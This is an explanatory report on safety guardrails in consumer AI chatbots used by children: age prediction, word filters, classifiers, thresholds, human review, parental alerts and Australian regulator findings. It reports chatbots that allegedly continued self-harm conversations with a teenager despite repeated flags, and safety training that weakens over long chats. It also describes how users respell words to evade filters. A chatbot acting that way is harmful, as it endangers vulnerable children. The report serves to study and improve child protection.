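# Safety guardrails in consumer AI services: word filters, human moderation, user reporting and the protection of children

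## What the guardrails are and how they fit together

A consumer AI service is an app or website where the public can talk to a generative AI model. The most popular is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families. Smaller services such as Character.AI and Chai offer conversations with invented characters. The model composes each reply instead of choosing it from a script, so it can produce things that nobody at the company approved, including sexual roleplay with a child or encouragement to self-harm. Guardrails are the measures that companies add to stop such output or limit its harm. They include word lists, programs that score messages for risk, staff who read conversations, and settings that parents control.

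### Assistants and companions

Researchers sort these services into two kinds, mostly by how companies market them. AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are general-purpose chatbots for tasks like homework, translation or trip planning. AI companions are chatbots that their makers present as friends, partners or characters. Some companion apps let users write the characters themselves, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes these characters as highly affirming and prone to flattery.

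Whether an app is labelled an assistant or a companion is a poor guide to what children do with it. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 for the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. Half of the children who had used an assistant had used one for something personal, such as advice about their health or a chat about their feelings. Assistant users were more likely than companion users to have asked for personal advice (46% against 28%). Companion users were more likely to have role played, flirted or hung out with the chatbot (43% against 28%), though the companion figures are based on only 77 children. A company that sells a homework helper therefore also needs guardrails for distress and loneliness.

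### How many children use them

In the Australian survey, which ran from 2 February to 4 March 2026, 79% of children had used an assistant or a companion, and 70% had used ChatGPT. Only 8% had used a companion, which eSafety estimates represents around 200,000 children. Among 10- to 12-year-olds, who are below ChatGPT's minimum age of 13, 64% had used an assistant.

Herbert and colleagues recruited these children through their parents, from an online panel of survey volunteers. They weighted the results to match the population but warn that children may have under-reported companion use, out of embarrassment or to hide it at home. This is plausible, because only 43% of the parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85% for assistants.

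Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from its Youth AI Safety Institute, reports a US survey with a stronger sample. The polling firm SSRS questioned 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March 2026. It reached them through parents on a panel that it recruits at random, mainly from postal addresses, and the margin of error is 3.8 percentage points. Two-thirds (67%) of the children had used AI chatbots. The share rose from 58% of those aged 9 to 12 to 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. The two countries' figures are not strictly comparable, because the Australian children picked apps from a list that included companions, while the American questionnaire gave only assistants as examples of chatbots.

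### One message from start to finish

Suppose a 13-year-old girl tells ChatGPT that she has stopped eating lunch and does not want her mother to know. The following steps vary by service, and some services lack several of them.

The **age check** came first, when she opened the account. If she gave her true date of birth, ChatGPT put her in its teen mode, which Common Sense Media describes as a bundle of settings, instructions and filters, with no separate model behind it. If she entered an adult's date of birth, a second check may still identify her as a minor. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a system that estimates whether an account's user is under 18, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the signals it uses: general topics of conversation, times of day, patterns of use, and how long the account has existed. These signals don't directly show who is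 using the account, and a new account has little history to analyze.

The **prompt filter** then checks what she typed. It may be a blocklist, which is a list of words or phrases that trigger some action, or a classifier, which is a model that scores how likely a text or image is to belong to a harmful category. Character.AI said it used both, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. A match can lead to a block, a warning or a help message. At Chai, a different model answers. Because the filter runs before any reply exists, it cannot catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question.

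The **model** then writes a reply based on her message, the conversation so far, the company's hidden instructions and, if the memory feature is on, notes from earlier chats. Training makes it likely to respond with concern and point her to help. But it has only text to go on, so it cannot check her claim if she adds that the question is for a health class. Safety training can also weaken over a long conversation, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

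A **reply filter** is the first check on what the model actually wrote. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as going against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors. The filter can't determine how the girl will take a reply or what she will do after reading it.

Most teams **display** the reply while that check is still running, betting that most replies are fine, according to a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team writing in Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*. A child may therefore read the first lines of a reply before the filter catches it, even when the filter works as designed.

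Software can also **flag** the conversation for later attention, using more than a single exchange as evidence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mainly concerns violence, explains that one message may look harmless while a pattern across a long conversation, or several conversations, does not.

**Human review** starts only when the software flags an exchange or somebody complains. For a flagged exchange, OpenAI's reviewers get the exchange itself, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour, and they decide whether to act, escalate the case or dismiss it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) points out that no human moderator takes part while the model generates its text, so this review happens afterwards.

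A **user report** can catch what every classifier missed. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports alongside automatic detection as a way for the company to learn of violations. But the girl has to recognise that the reply was wrong, find the form and want to use it. If the reply gave her tips for hiding skipped lunches, she may well have been grateful for it and not want to report it.

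The last guardrail is the **parental alert**, which works only if a parent and the girl have linked their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers look at a possible case of self-harm or disordered eating before any alert goes out by email, text or push notification. Her mother would get a short description of the type of concern, but no transcript. OpenAI cautions that alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss things. An alert reaches her mother only if the age check is right, the accounts are linked, the system flags the conversation and the reviewer decides that it warrants an alert.

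### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and somebody at the company has to set the threshold, which is the lowest score that triggers action. For example, a classifier might score messages for self-harm from 0 to 1 (the numbers here are invented). A boy types "this homework is killing me" and the message scores 0.35. Another boy, who is in real trouble, types "I can't see the point any more", which is vaguer and scores 0.30.

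With the threshold at 0.5, both messages pass. The second boy's message is a false negative, one the filter should have caught but missed. If the threshold is lowered to 0.25, he gets a hotline number, but so does the boy with the homework. The homework message is then a false positive, a harmless message that the filter flags. No threshold gets both right, because the harmless message has the higher score. Only a better classifier, or one that uses more of the conversation, could separate them.

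OpenAI has described both kinds of error in its own product. In August 2025 the company admitted that its filters had missed some content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier rated it as less severe than it was, and said it was adjusting its thresholds. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), it accepts that some parental alerts will go out when there is no real danger, because it considers that better than staying silent. The right balance depends on the step. A false positive at the reply filter may deny a child a straight answer about puberty, while a mistaken alert brings a parent into a conversation that the child thought was private.

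### What changed after social media

Companies developed many of these tools for social media. On Facebook, a user writes a post, other users read it, and the company decides whether it stays up. Forum AI describes how moderators there learned to rely on behaviour more than on words. People tried to evade filters by misspelling slurs or putting text inside images, but the speed and pattern of resharing still revealed coordinated campaigns. A chat with an AI model has no resharing to track, so although companies can still compare behaviour across accounts, they depend far more on the text itself. There is also no post to take down, because the service composes the reply on the spot.

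Fewer people can also report a chatbot's reply than a public post. Any reader can report a post, but usually only the child who received the reply sees it.

On the other hand, the company now runs the system that writes the harmful text. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that this probably makes moderation much more effective than on social media, because one corporation controls both how the content is made and how it is policed. The argument has some merit, since an AI company can retrain a model that writes harmful text, while a social network has no such control over its users. But it fits OpenAI, which builds its own models, better than it fits the small companion services. Chub AI told eSafety that all its models were "community fine-tuned", meaning that members of an open platform had adapted and shared them, and it ran no filter on their replies. Where companion apps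 let users publish the characters they create, the company can also take those characters down, as a social network does with posts. Chai reported removing characters from its public feed when its classifiers judged them inappropriate for children.

Some laws were also written for the older arrangement. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography services. The regulator Ofcom explained how the Act applies to chatbots in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (December 2025). The Act does not cover a chatbot that only talks one-to-one with its user, does not search several websites and cannot generate pornography, according to the law firm RPC's summary, *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots*. On 16 February 2026 the UK government announced that it would bring chatbot providers under the Act's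 duties on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026).

### The Australian transparency report

On 16 October 2025, Australia's regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices requiring the makers of four companion services, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, to answer questions. For July to September 2025, they had to report how each service checked ages and enforced its rules, how many safety staff it had, which models it used, how it trained and tested them, and how it filtered prompts and replies. eSafety published a summary of their answers in March 2026.

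eSafety did not test any of the answers. It expected the companies to respond truthfully and ran no technical checks of its own. An admission that a safeguard was missing therefore deserves more trust than a statement that one was in place, since no company gains by confessing to a gap. The regulator also asked for the error rate of each tool, and none of the published answers contains a figure. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low; Chub AI had no rates at all; Nomi had stopped recording some and did not know others; and Character.AI replied that its monitoring methods did not translate into such a metric.

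The filter figures also need care because they give the share of a service's models that had a filter, and a single unfiltered model might account for most of the conversations. The data are worldwide unless eSafety states otherwise, and eSafety withheld some details that could affect public safety.

Chub AI has since withdrawn from Australia, and Character.AI introduced age checks there in early 2026 and closed its chat function to Australian users under 18. Chai stopped offering free access in the country, and Nomi committed to further age checks.

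## Word lists and profanity filters

The simplest kind of prompt filter is the blocklist, which chat rooms and online games used long before generative AI. Some AI services still use blocklists, usually with classifiers, though Chub AI relied on a list alone to filter some of the worst material.

### How a filter matches words

A typical filter works in four steps:

1. It normalises the text. Capitals become small letters, extra spaces disappear, and look-alike characters turn into the letters they resemble, so that "@" becomes "a".
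2. It splits the text into words at the spaces and punctuation marks.
3. It compares each word with the list. If the list contains phrases, it also compares runs of two or more words.
4. If it finds a match, it blocks the message, masks the word with symbols, shows a warning or shows a help message.

The order matters. A filter that removed punctuation before replacing look-alike characters would throw away the "@" and keep only part of the word.

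Suppose a chatbot's filter blocks any message that matches a list of two words, "damn" and "ass". One version of the filter compares whole words, while another looks for the listed letters anywhere, even inside longer words. The table shows what each version does with four invented messages from children.

| Message | Whole words only | Letters anywhere | Should the filter step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
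| "That damn test is finally over!" | Blocks | Blocks | No |
| "My history assignment is due on Friday." | Passes | Blocks | No |
| "Write a post calling Mia a dumb @ss." | Blocks | Blocks | Yes |
| "How can I hide that I've stopped eating?" | Passes | Passes | Yes |

The whole-word filter gets two messages right, the assignment and the post about Mia. The other version gets only the post right. Both would miss the post if they skipped the look-alike replacement. They catch it partly by luck, because they detect the swear word and have no test for bullying. If the child had asked for a post calling Mia ugly and stupid, the request would have passed.

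### The Scunthorpe problem

The mistake with "assignment" is known as the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscene word. In April 1996 the profanity filter of AOL, an American internet provider, stopped people in the town from opening accounts. In 2004 the designer of a website for schoolchildren about the Romans in Sussex complained that many school networks blocked any web address with "sex" in it.

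Whole-word matching prevents these errors, and so does a list of exempt names. But some filters search inside words because people hide swear words by running them into other words or spacing out the letters. A filter can catch spaced-out letters by deleting every space, but it then turns "gas stove" into "gasstove", which contains "ass".

Neither remedy helps when a whole word has two meanings. Facebook's filters against child exploitation matched the abbreviation "CP", and the cerebral palsy charity CP Teens UK lost its page for a year.

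In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of error in AutoMod, the tool that streamers on the live-streaming site Twitch use to moderate their chat. AutoMod uses machine learning, not just a word list, but the researchers found that it still relies heavily on particular words. They picked 20 sensitive phrases and had an AI model write harmless sentences around them, for instance to educate or encourage people. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's own rules allow such uses when the intent is clear.

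### Disguised and misspelt words

People have long changed the spelling of words to get round word lists. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) described lists of forbidden words as hard to write because new spellings keep appearing. Online communities have since developed vocabularies of substitute words to avoid moderation. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) calls these vocabularies "algospeak".

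The best recent evidence from a platform used by many children comes from Roblox, a gaming service with nearly 144 million daily users. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded about 2 million chat messages in four popular games, each in a version for ages 9 and up and another for ages 13 and up. Roblox uses hash signs to mask text that breaks its rules, and it had masked at least part of about 4% of the messages. Its filter isn't purely a word list, since it sometimes masks a whole phrase. It usually caught common swear words in their normal spelling but often missed altered spellings and code words.

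The researchers also read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose chat Roblox had masked before. Many of these users tried again with a new spelling, an abbreviation or a message split over several lines. Masking makes this easier because the sender sees at once which version failed. A chatbot that names the forbidden word in its warning would have the same weakness.

Shukla and colleagues tested Twitch's AutoMod filter on 50 offensive phrases, using an AI model to disguise each in six ways. AutoMod caught all of the undisguised phrases but only 4% of those with certain disguises. It did much better with some very common slurs, recognising all but one type of disguise, so a company can catch many disguised versions of the few words it cares about most.

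Children also misspell words by accident. Kaushik and Hasan noticed that many Roblox messages had the spelling mistakes and acronyms of people still learning to write, and they admit that they may not have recognised some of the younger generation's slang. Missing a misspelled word matters far more when a list triggers a crisis message than when it filters profanity. If a 10-year-old types "suiside" by mistake, a filter that requires an exact match would not give her a hotline number.

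A filter can catch misspellings through approximate matching, which flags any word that differs from a listed word by, say, one letter. This catches "suiside" but also flags "dawn" because it is one letter away from "damn". Kaushik and Hasan still recommend approximate matching, combined with regularly updated lists of slang and code words. Someone has to keep those lists up to date, and two of the four companion services that eSafety questioned had no dedicated safety staff.

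### How much a list misses

Researchers usually describe a filter's errors by its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches, and its precision, the share of messages it flags that are harmful.

A company's accuracy figure for its filter can mislead. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) simulates a ten-word filter on 1.7 million online comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. Of the comments the filter flagged, 58% were toxic (its precision), and it caught 33% of all the toxic comments (its recall). Yet it sorted nearly 95% of all comments correctly (its accuracy). A filter that flagged nothing would have scored about 94%, because most of the comments were harmless.

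A much longer list can miss very little if the subject has its own vocabulary. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers built a list of 6,178 technical terms to keep dangerous biology out of the text used to train AI models. They had a language model extract the terms from 15,231 scientific papers, then check that each term on its own pointed to a biological risk. The list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch (its recall), but only 58% of the documents it flagged belonged in that group (its precision). Precision fell to 44% when the test included more general web pages. So many false alarms may be acceptable when the result is less training text, but they would be much harder to accept in a chatbot that refused a large share of harmless biology homework.

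Most of what endangers children has no distinctive vocabulary for a word list to match. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), Wang, Yurechko and colleagues asked 37 people without programming skills to build filters for YouTube comments. Each person marked 100 comments as ones to keep or remove, then had 15 minutes with each of three methods. The keyword filters were about as precise as filters people made by describing to a language model what they wanted removed, but their recall (the share of unwanted comments they caught) was 23 percentage points lower. One participant could easily think of words for profanity but had no idea which words to list for violence. Others left out words they knew would also catch innocent comments.

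Amateurs wrote these keyword filters in limited time, and recall was still rising when they had to stop. A company with months to work on it would write a better list. But the language models were from two years ago, so the gap could be wider today.

### Harm without a banned word

The Twitch audit tested more directly how a filter handles harmful messages with no obvious keyword. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages that Shukla and colleagues sent it, and 89.8% of the ones it missed contained no swear words. When the team replaced the ordinary name of the targeted group with a slur in 110 of the missed messages, AutoMod caught all of them.

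Twitch also stops some messages before they reach AutoMod, apparently with a plain blocklist. When the researchers switched AutoMod off, this earlier filter on its own stopped 0.18% of the hateful messages in a collection that relies on stereotypes and insinuation. It also seemed to cover some groups better than others. In one test, it accounted for 37.4% of the hate against Black people that Twitch caught, compared with 6.1% of that against Jews and 8.6% of that against Muslims.

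Grooming is the more worrying case for children. An adult who asks a child's age, pays a compliment and suggests moving to another app may never use a listed word. A language model flagged 1,255 Roblox conversations as possible grooming. Kaushik and Hasan reviewed 80 of them and confirmed 54, all from chat that had already passed through Roblox's filter. They consider their findings a lower bound because the model had missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations in a test sample.

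Children in danger often avoid the obvious words too. They may mention an injury in the middle of a homework question, or describe their own trouble as a friend's. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, wrote five messages of this kind and sent them to six popular chatbots. None of the 30 replies included the open, gentle follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. If language models mostly miss such hints, a word list is unlikely to catch them.

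Filtering profanity is therefore a different job from preventing harm. A profanity filter keeps the language in an app suitable for a young audience, which many parents want, but the two aims can conflict. If a boy writes, "I feel like crap and nobody would miss me," a filter that blocks the message because of "crap" cuts him off when he is asking for help.

### What AI companies use lists for

The four companion services that eSafety questioned used word lists in different ways between July and September 2025. Character.AI had a list of terms related to suicide and self-harm, and when a user's prompt matched one, the service directed the user to support. This is a sensible use of a list, and the list can be long, because a false positive does little harm if someone who was joking sees a hotline number. Even a long list will miss a boy who writes that he can't see the point any more, unless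 it includes his exact phrase. In its under-18 version, Character.AI also ran a classifier over the model's replies to decide when to offer help.

Character.AI also banned keywords related to sexual content, self-harm and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) in prompts, but it combined these blocklists with classifiers. The company said its under-18 version used classifiers for this purpose.

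Chub AI had no such backup and relied solely on a blocklist of words and phrases to stop prompts for new CSEA material, meaning material not yet in the databases of confirmed abuse images. The list covered 56% of its models, and the rest had no filter for these prompts. Chub AI did not filter prompts about self-harm or pornography on any model. This is the weakest use of a list in eSafety's findings. People who want abuse material have a strong motive to learn which words to avoid, and because Chub AI did not filter replies either, a reworded prompt met no further automatic check.

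Nomi used keyword lists on some of its image and video models to detect prompts for child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) material, self-harm and pornography, and another list to detect CSEA material in the models' output. It also blocked certain words and descriptions when users created characters, to prevent characters that present as minors. Keyword lists probably suit image generators better than long conversations, since users usually have to name what they want a picture to show.

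Chai told eSafety that it classified the user's intent instead of flagging keywords. That makes sense for an app built around fiction, because a filter for violent words would repeatedly flag a murder mystery.

### Lists that users control

Social media users can often write their own word lists. Twitch streamers can ban specific words from their chat and set the strictness of the profanity filter on a five-point scale, while viewers can hide certain categories of message for themselves. Participants in the experiment by Wang and colleagues liked keyword rules best when they wanted to avoid a specific topic or event. A personal list could help a child who doesn't want a chatbot to mention a dead pet, but it can't protect her from topics she hasn't foreseen.

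Chai and Chub AI offered a much cruder control, which turned "not safe for work" material on or off. That label, as eSafety defines it, usually covers profanity as well as sexual and violent content, so users could not allow swearing and block the rest. Users controlled the setting themselves, and neither service had a robust way to tell whether a user was a child.

### Why companies keep using them

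Companies still use word lists because they are fast and need far less computing than running a language model on every message. A company can also add a new term as soon as somebody reports it. The same message always gets the same result, and when the filter makes a mistake, staff can find the entry that caused it. Wang and colleagues found that keyword rules gave people more control over their filter and a clearer view of how it worked than the other methods did.

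An outside auditor could in principle read a blocklist line by line and identify missing words, which nobody can do with a classifier. Publishing the list would also tell people which words to avoid, so a company has a fair reason to show it only to a regulator. Even then, the regulator could learn from the list which words are missing, but not how often the filter misses children in danger.

Kaushik and Hasan suggest using word lists and approximate matching to catch slang and respelled swear words, where these methods may work better than language models and cost less. Services could then reserve language models for detecting grooming and other dangers that only become visible over several messages.

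## Classifiers that check prompts and replies

A moderation classifier scores a message as a whole instead of searching it for listed words. It can give "nobody would miss me" a high score for self-harm even though each word is harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes classifiers as a primary layer of defence for large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. How well a classifier protects a child depends on which harms its developers chose to cover, which examples they collected, and what the service does with the score.

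### How a classifier learns

Developers start with a list of harm categories. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3, a classifier that other companies can download, has 14 hazard categories, while Google's ShieldGemma has four: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. A chatbot reply that encourages a lonely 12-year-old to drop her friends doesn't clearly fit any of these four.

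People then label examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy. OpenAI uses thousands of examples for a classifier of this type, and Alibaba trained its Qwen3Guard models on more than 1.19 million. When trained labellers disagree, the classifier has no consistent answer to learn from. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe their labelling process in *YouthSafe*. They collected chats from 15 people aged 13 to 21 and split them into 3,999 short exchanges. Three researchers independently labelled the same 15% of the exchanges, compared their answers and rewrote unclear definitions before dividing up the rest. Their agreement on whether an exchange was risky reached 0.84, where 1 would be complete agreement.

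During training, a program adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The program does not use the written policy. As OpenAI explains, the classifier has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common, and it may infer them wrongly. If most of the self-harm examples come from adults, for instance, it may give too low a score to a message about self-harm worded the way a 12-year-old would word it.

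Modern classifiers work on a numerical representation of a sentence's meaning, which helps with short, vague messages. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of sorting prompts about risks to teenagers into five topics, such as self-harm or substance use. A method based on word counts sorted 70% of them correctly, and one based on sentence meaning sorted 85% correctly.

### From a score to an action

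The finished classifier gives each message a score for every category. In one test on social media posts, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used ten harm labels. A post counted as safe if all ten scores were below a threshold of 0.5, and otherwise received the label with the highest score. A company can also set a separate threshold for each category, for example a low one for child sexual exploitation and a higher one for insults.

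The company then has to decide how to act on the result. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* explains that ChatGPT checks prompts, replies and uploads with an internal version of the Moderation API, a classifier also available to outside developers. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the model from responding. It may also stop the user from sharing the chat and, in rare cases, ban the account.

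A high score doesn't protect a user unless the service acts on it. A lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 above 90%, while ChatGPT continued the conversation (Tech Policy Press, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). OpenAI said in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). If the complaint's figures are right, the classifier detected the danger repeatedly, and a more accurate one would not have fixed the problem.

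### Prompts, finished replies and replies in progress

A service can run a classifier on the prompt, on the finished reply, or on the reply while the model is still writing it. Checking the finished reply gives the classifier the most text to judge, but the user has to wait. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) timed two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model. The smaller one produced a token, which is a word or part of a word, every 9.8 milliseconds, and the larger one every 99.2 milliseconds. A user waiting for a finished reply of 300 tokens would therefore see a blank screen for about 3 seconds with the smaller model and 30 seconds with the larger one.

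Checking each token as it appears avoids the wait, as long as the classifier is faster than the model. A classifier that needs 20 milliseconds per decision would easily keep up with the larger model but fall behind the smaller one. Checking token by token also means judging unfinished sentences. For example, "You should stop eating" might end with "so late at night" or with harmful advice.

*SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking whole sentences as a compromise. The service holds back each sentence until the classifier has approved it, while the model writes the next one, so the user sees the text with a short delay. The service still can't take back the start of a reply that turns harmful in its fifth sentence, because the child has already read the first four.

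### Harm that builds over a conversation

Suppose that on Monday a girl asks a chatbot for a low-calorie lunch, on Wednesday for an excuse to miss a family dinner, and on Friday for praise for her weight loss. Each message might score 0.2 or 0.3 for eating disorders, below a threshold of 0.5, although a friend who heard all three would worry.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this kind of failure as a conversation that is harmful as a whole, in which every exchange scores below the threshold but a score that took earlier exchanges into account would have exceeded its own threshold. Lowering the threshold for single messages is a poor remedy because it would also flag harmless requests, such as those for a low-calorie lunch.

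In some real cases, the danger may have grown slowly. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites two reported suicides of people who had talked intensively with companion chatbots for weeks or months, though it cautions that the reports do not establish the cause. Grooming also builds slowly. Kaushik and Hasan grouped the Roblox messages they studied into conversations of 50 lines because the same message can be innocent in one conversation and grooming in another.

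Giving the classifier the whole history takes more computing, and language models tend to make less use of information in the middle of a long text, which is one reason Kaushik and Hasan stopped at 50 lines. A child who talks to a companion every day for three months produces far more text than that.

*SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead keeps a profile of the teenager, covering age, family situation, mood and similar details, and updates it after each message. The system uses the profile and the conversation to look for risks, then rewrites a risky prompt before the chatbot answers. In a test on 276 three-message dialogues that start innocently and become riskier, it reduced the share of harmful replies across nine models from 17.1% to 5.3%. This result probably overstates the system's effectiveness, since its list of risks covers the same seven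 categories as the test dialogues. A service that used it would also have to keep notes on children's families and moods, which many parents would dislike.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates to help ChatGPT pick up subtle or changing signs of risk over time.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

To change what an ordinary classifier looks for, a company has to label new examples and retrain it. A newer type reads the policy each time it classifies something. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, and anyone can download it in two sizes. A developer gives it a written policy and a message, and it produces a decision and its reasoning. If a dangerous new challenge spreads among teenagers, the developer can add a paragraph to the policy the same day.

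OpenAI found that, despite this flexibility, gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples. It also needs too much time and computing to check everything on a large platform. Internally, OpenAI combines the two types. For self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out messages that might be relevant, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner reviews them against a detailed policy. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of the computing.

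OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports an internal test in which each model had to judge a text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right for every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of the texts fully right and Safety Reasoner got 52.2%. The scores show that even OpenAI's own tool often makes at least one mistake when it applies several policies together. They don't mean that half of all individual decisions were wrong, because a single mistake made the whole answer count as incorrect.

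The quality of the policy matters a great deal. In *GRANDGUARD*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on prompts that are riskier for older adults, such as a question about repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark. OpenAI's moderation classifier caught 5.7% of the risky prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 38% without a special policy. With a policy about older people's risks, gpt-oss-safeguard reached 90.9% accuracy. A version of Llama Guard 3 that the researchers retrained on such prompts reached 96.2%. The same team wrote the policy, the training examples and the test, so these gains would probably be smaller elsewhere. But the problem is very similar for children, because the danger also depends on who is asking.

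In March 2026 OpenAI published six ready-made policies for teenagers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI calls them a starting point and doesn't guarantee that they make an app safe. None covers emotional dependence on a chatbot, but the organisation everyone.AI wrote a separate policy for that. Such gaps matter because a classifier that reads a policy may label anything outside it as safe, as *SingGuard* (2026) notes about its own model.

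### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if harmful messages are rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million messages a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 9,500 messages a day and wrongly flag about 1 million. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any large service.

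| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 999,900 | 1,009,400 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 98,990,100 | 98,990,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 100,000,000 |

The classifier makes the right decision on 99% of messages, but fewer than 1% of its flags are correct (9,500 out of 1,009,400). Reviewing each flag for one minute would take about 2,100 people working eight hours a day. The service would still miss the 500 harmful messages that the classifier didn't flag.

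For half of its flags to be right, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about 1 harmless message in 10,500, instead of 1 in 100. A more realistic solution is a second check, like the one OpenAI uses for self-harm. Suppose a slower classifier with the same error rates re-examines only the flagged messages. It would again flag 9,025 harmful messages and 9,999 harmless ones, so 47% of the remaining flags would be right. The two checks together would miss 975 harmful messages instead of 500. This calculation assumes that the classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but in practice both may well flag the same harmless joke.

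### A lower threshold for minors

Character.AI told eSafety that it had adjusted the classifiers in its under-18 version to filter a larger share of content on harmful topics. One way to do this is to lower the threshold for flagging a message. Suppose that 10 million of the 100 million daily messages come from teenagers' accounts and that 1,000 of them are harmful. Suppose also that a lower threshold raises the share of harmful messages caught from 95% to 99% and raises the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged from 1% to 5%.

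| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for adults | 950 | 50 | 99,990 |
| Lower, for minors | 990 | 10 | 499,950 |

The lower threshold catches 40 more harmful messages and causes about 400,000 more false alarms, or 10,000 for each extra harmful message caught. That may be acceptable if a flag only adds a hotline number to the reply, but not if it leaves hundreds of thousands of harmless messages unanswered. A company can avoid blocking some of those harmless messages by using several thresholds, with a low one for offering help and a higher one for blocking.

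No threshold helps much if the classifier gives a harmful message a score close to zero. This happens when the harm is outside its categories or unlike its examples, and tests with children's conversations suggest it happens often.

### How well classifiers detect risks to children

Yu and colleagues ran the most detailed test, using 2,921 exchanges between a young person and a chatbot. Of these, 797 came from real chats and the rest from dialogues written by AI models. They had labelled 1,852 of the 2,921 exchanges as risky. They tested five existing classifiers and a sixth, YouthSafe, which they had trained on other exchanges from the same collection. The last column of the table is calculated from the precision and recall they report.

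| Classifier | Risky exchanges caught | Safe exchanges wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.1% | 1% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 23% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 6% |
| Aegis | 45% | 12% |
| Aegis with youth risk categories | 66% | 23% |
| YouthSafe | 89% | 21% |

OpenAI's classifier caught 85 of the 1,852 risky exchanges. It raised very few false alarms, which suggests that its developers designed it to catch obvious violations. The existing classifiers each missed between 57% and 100% of cases involving harm to a child's development, social life or learning, compared with 17% for YouthSafe.

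When the researchers gave Aegis their own risk categories, it caught 66% of the risky exchanges instead of 45% without retraining, but it also wrongly flagged almost twice as many safe ones. With the same categories, Llama Guard 3 caught 8.3% of the risky exchanges instead of 8.1%.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of threshold, since a lower one would have caught more risky exchanges. Yu and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that summarises precision across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.81 and YouthSafe 0.94. Random guessing would score about 0.63, because 63% of the exchanges were risky. So Llama Guard 3 was better at ranking exchanges by risk than its 8% suggests, but still well behind YouthSafe.

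These figures are not a reliable measure of how often ChatGPT or any other app fails. ChatGPT uses an internal version of the Moderation API, which may differ from the public one, and the model's own training is a separate safeguard. The definition of risk was also broad enough to include a chatbot giving relationship advice, which many parents would not mind and a general-purpose classifier would not be expected to flag.

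YouthSafe's result also calls for caution. It had an advantage because it was trained on exchanges similar to those in the test, and it still wrongly flagged about a fifth of the safe ones. That error rate is acceptable in a test where most exchanges are risky, but it would make automatic blocking unworkable on a service where nearly all of them are harmless.

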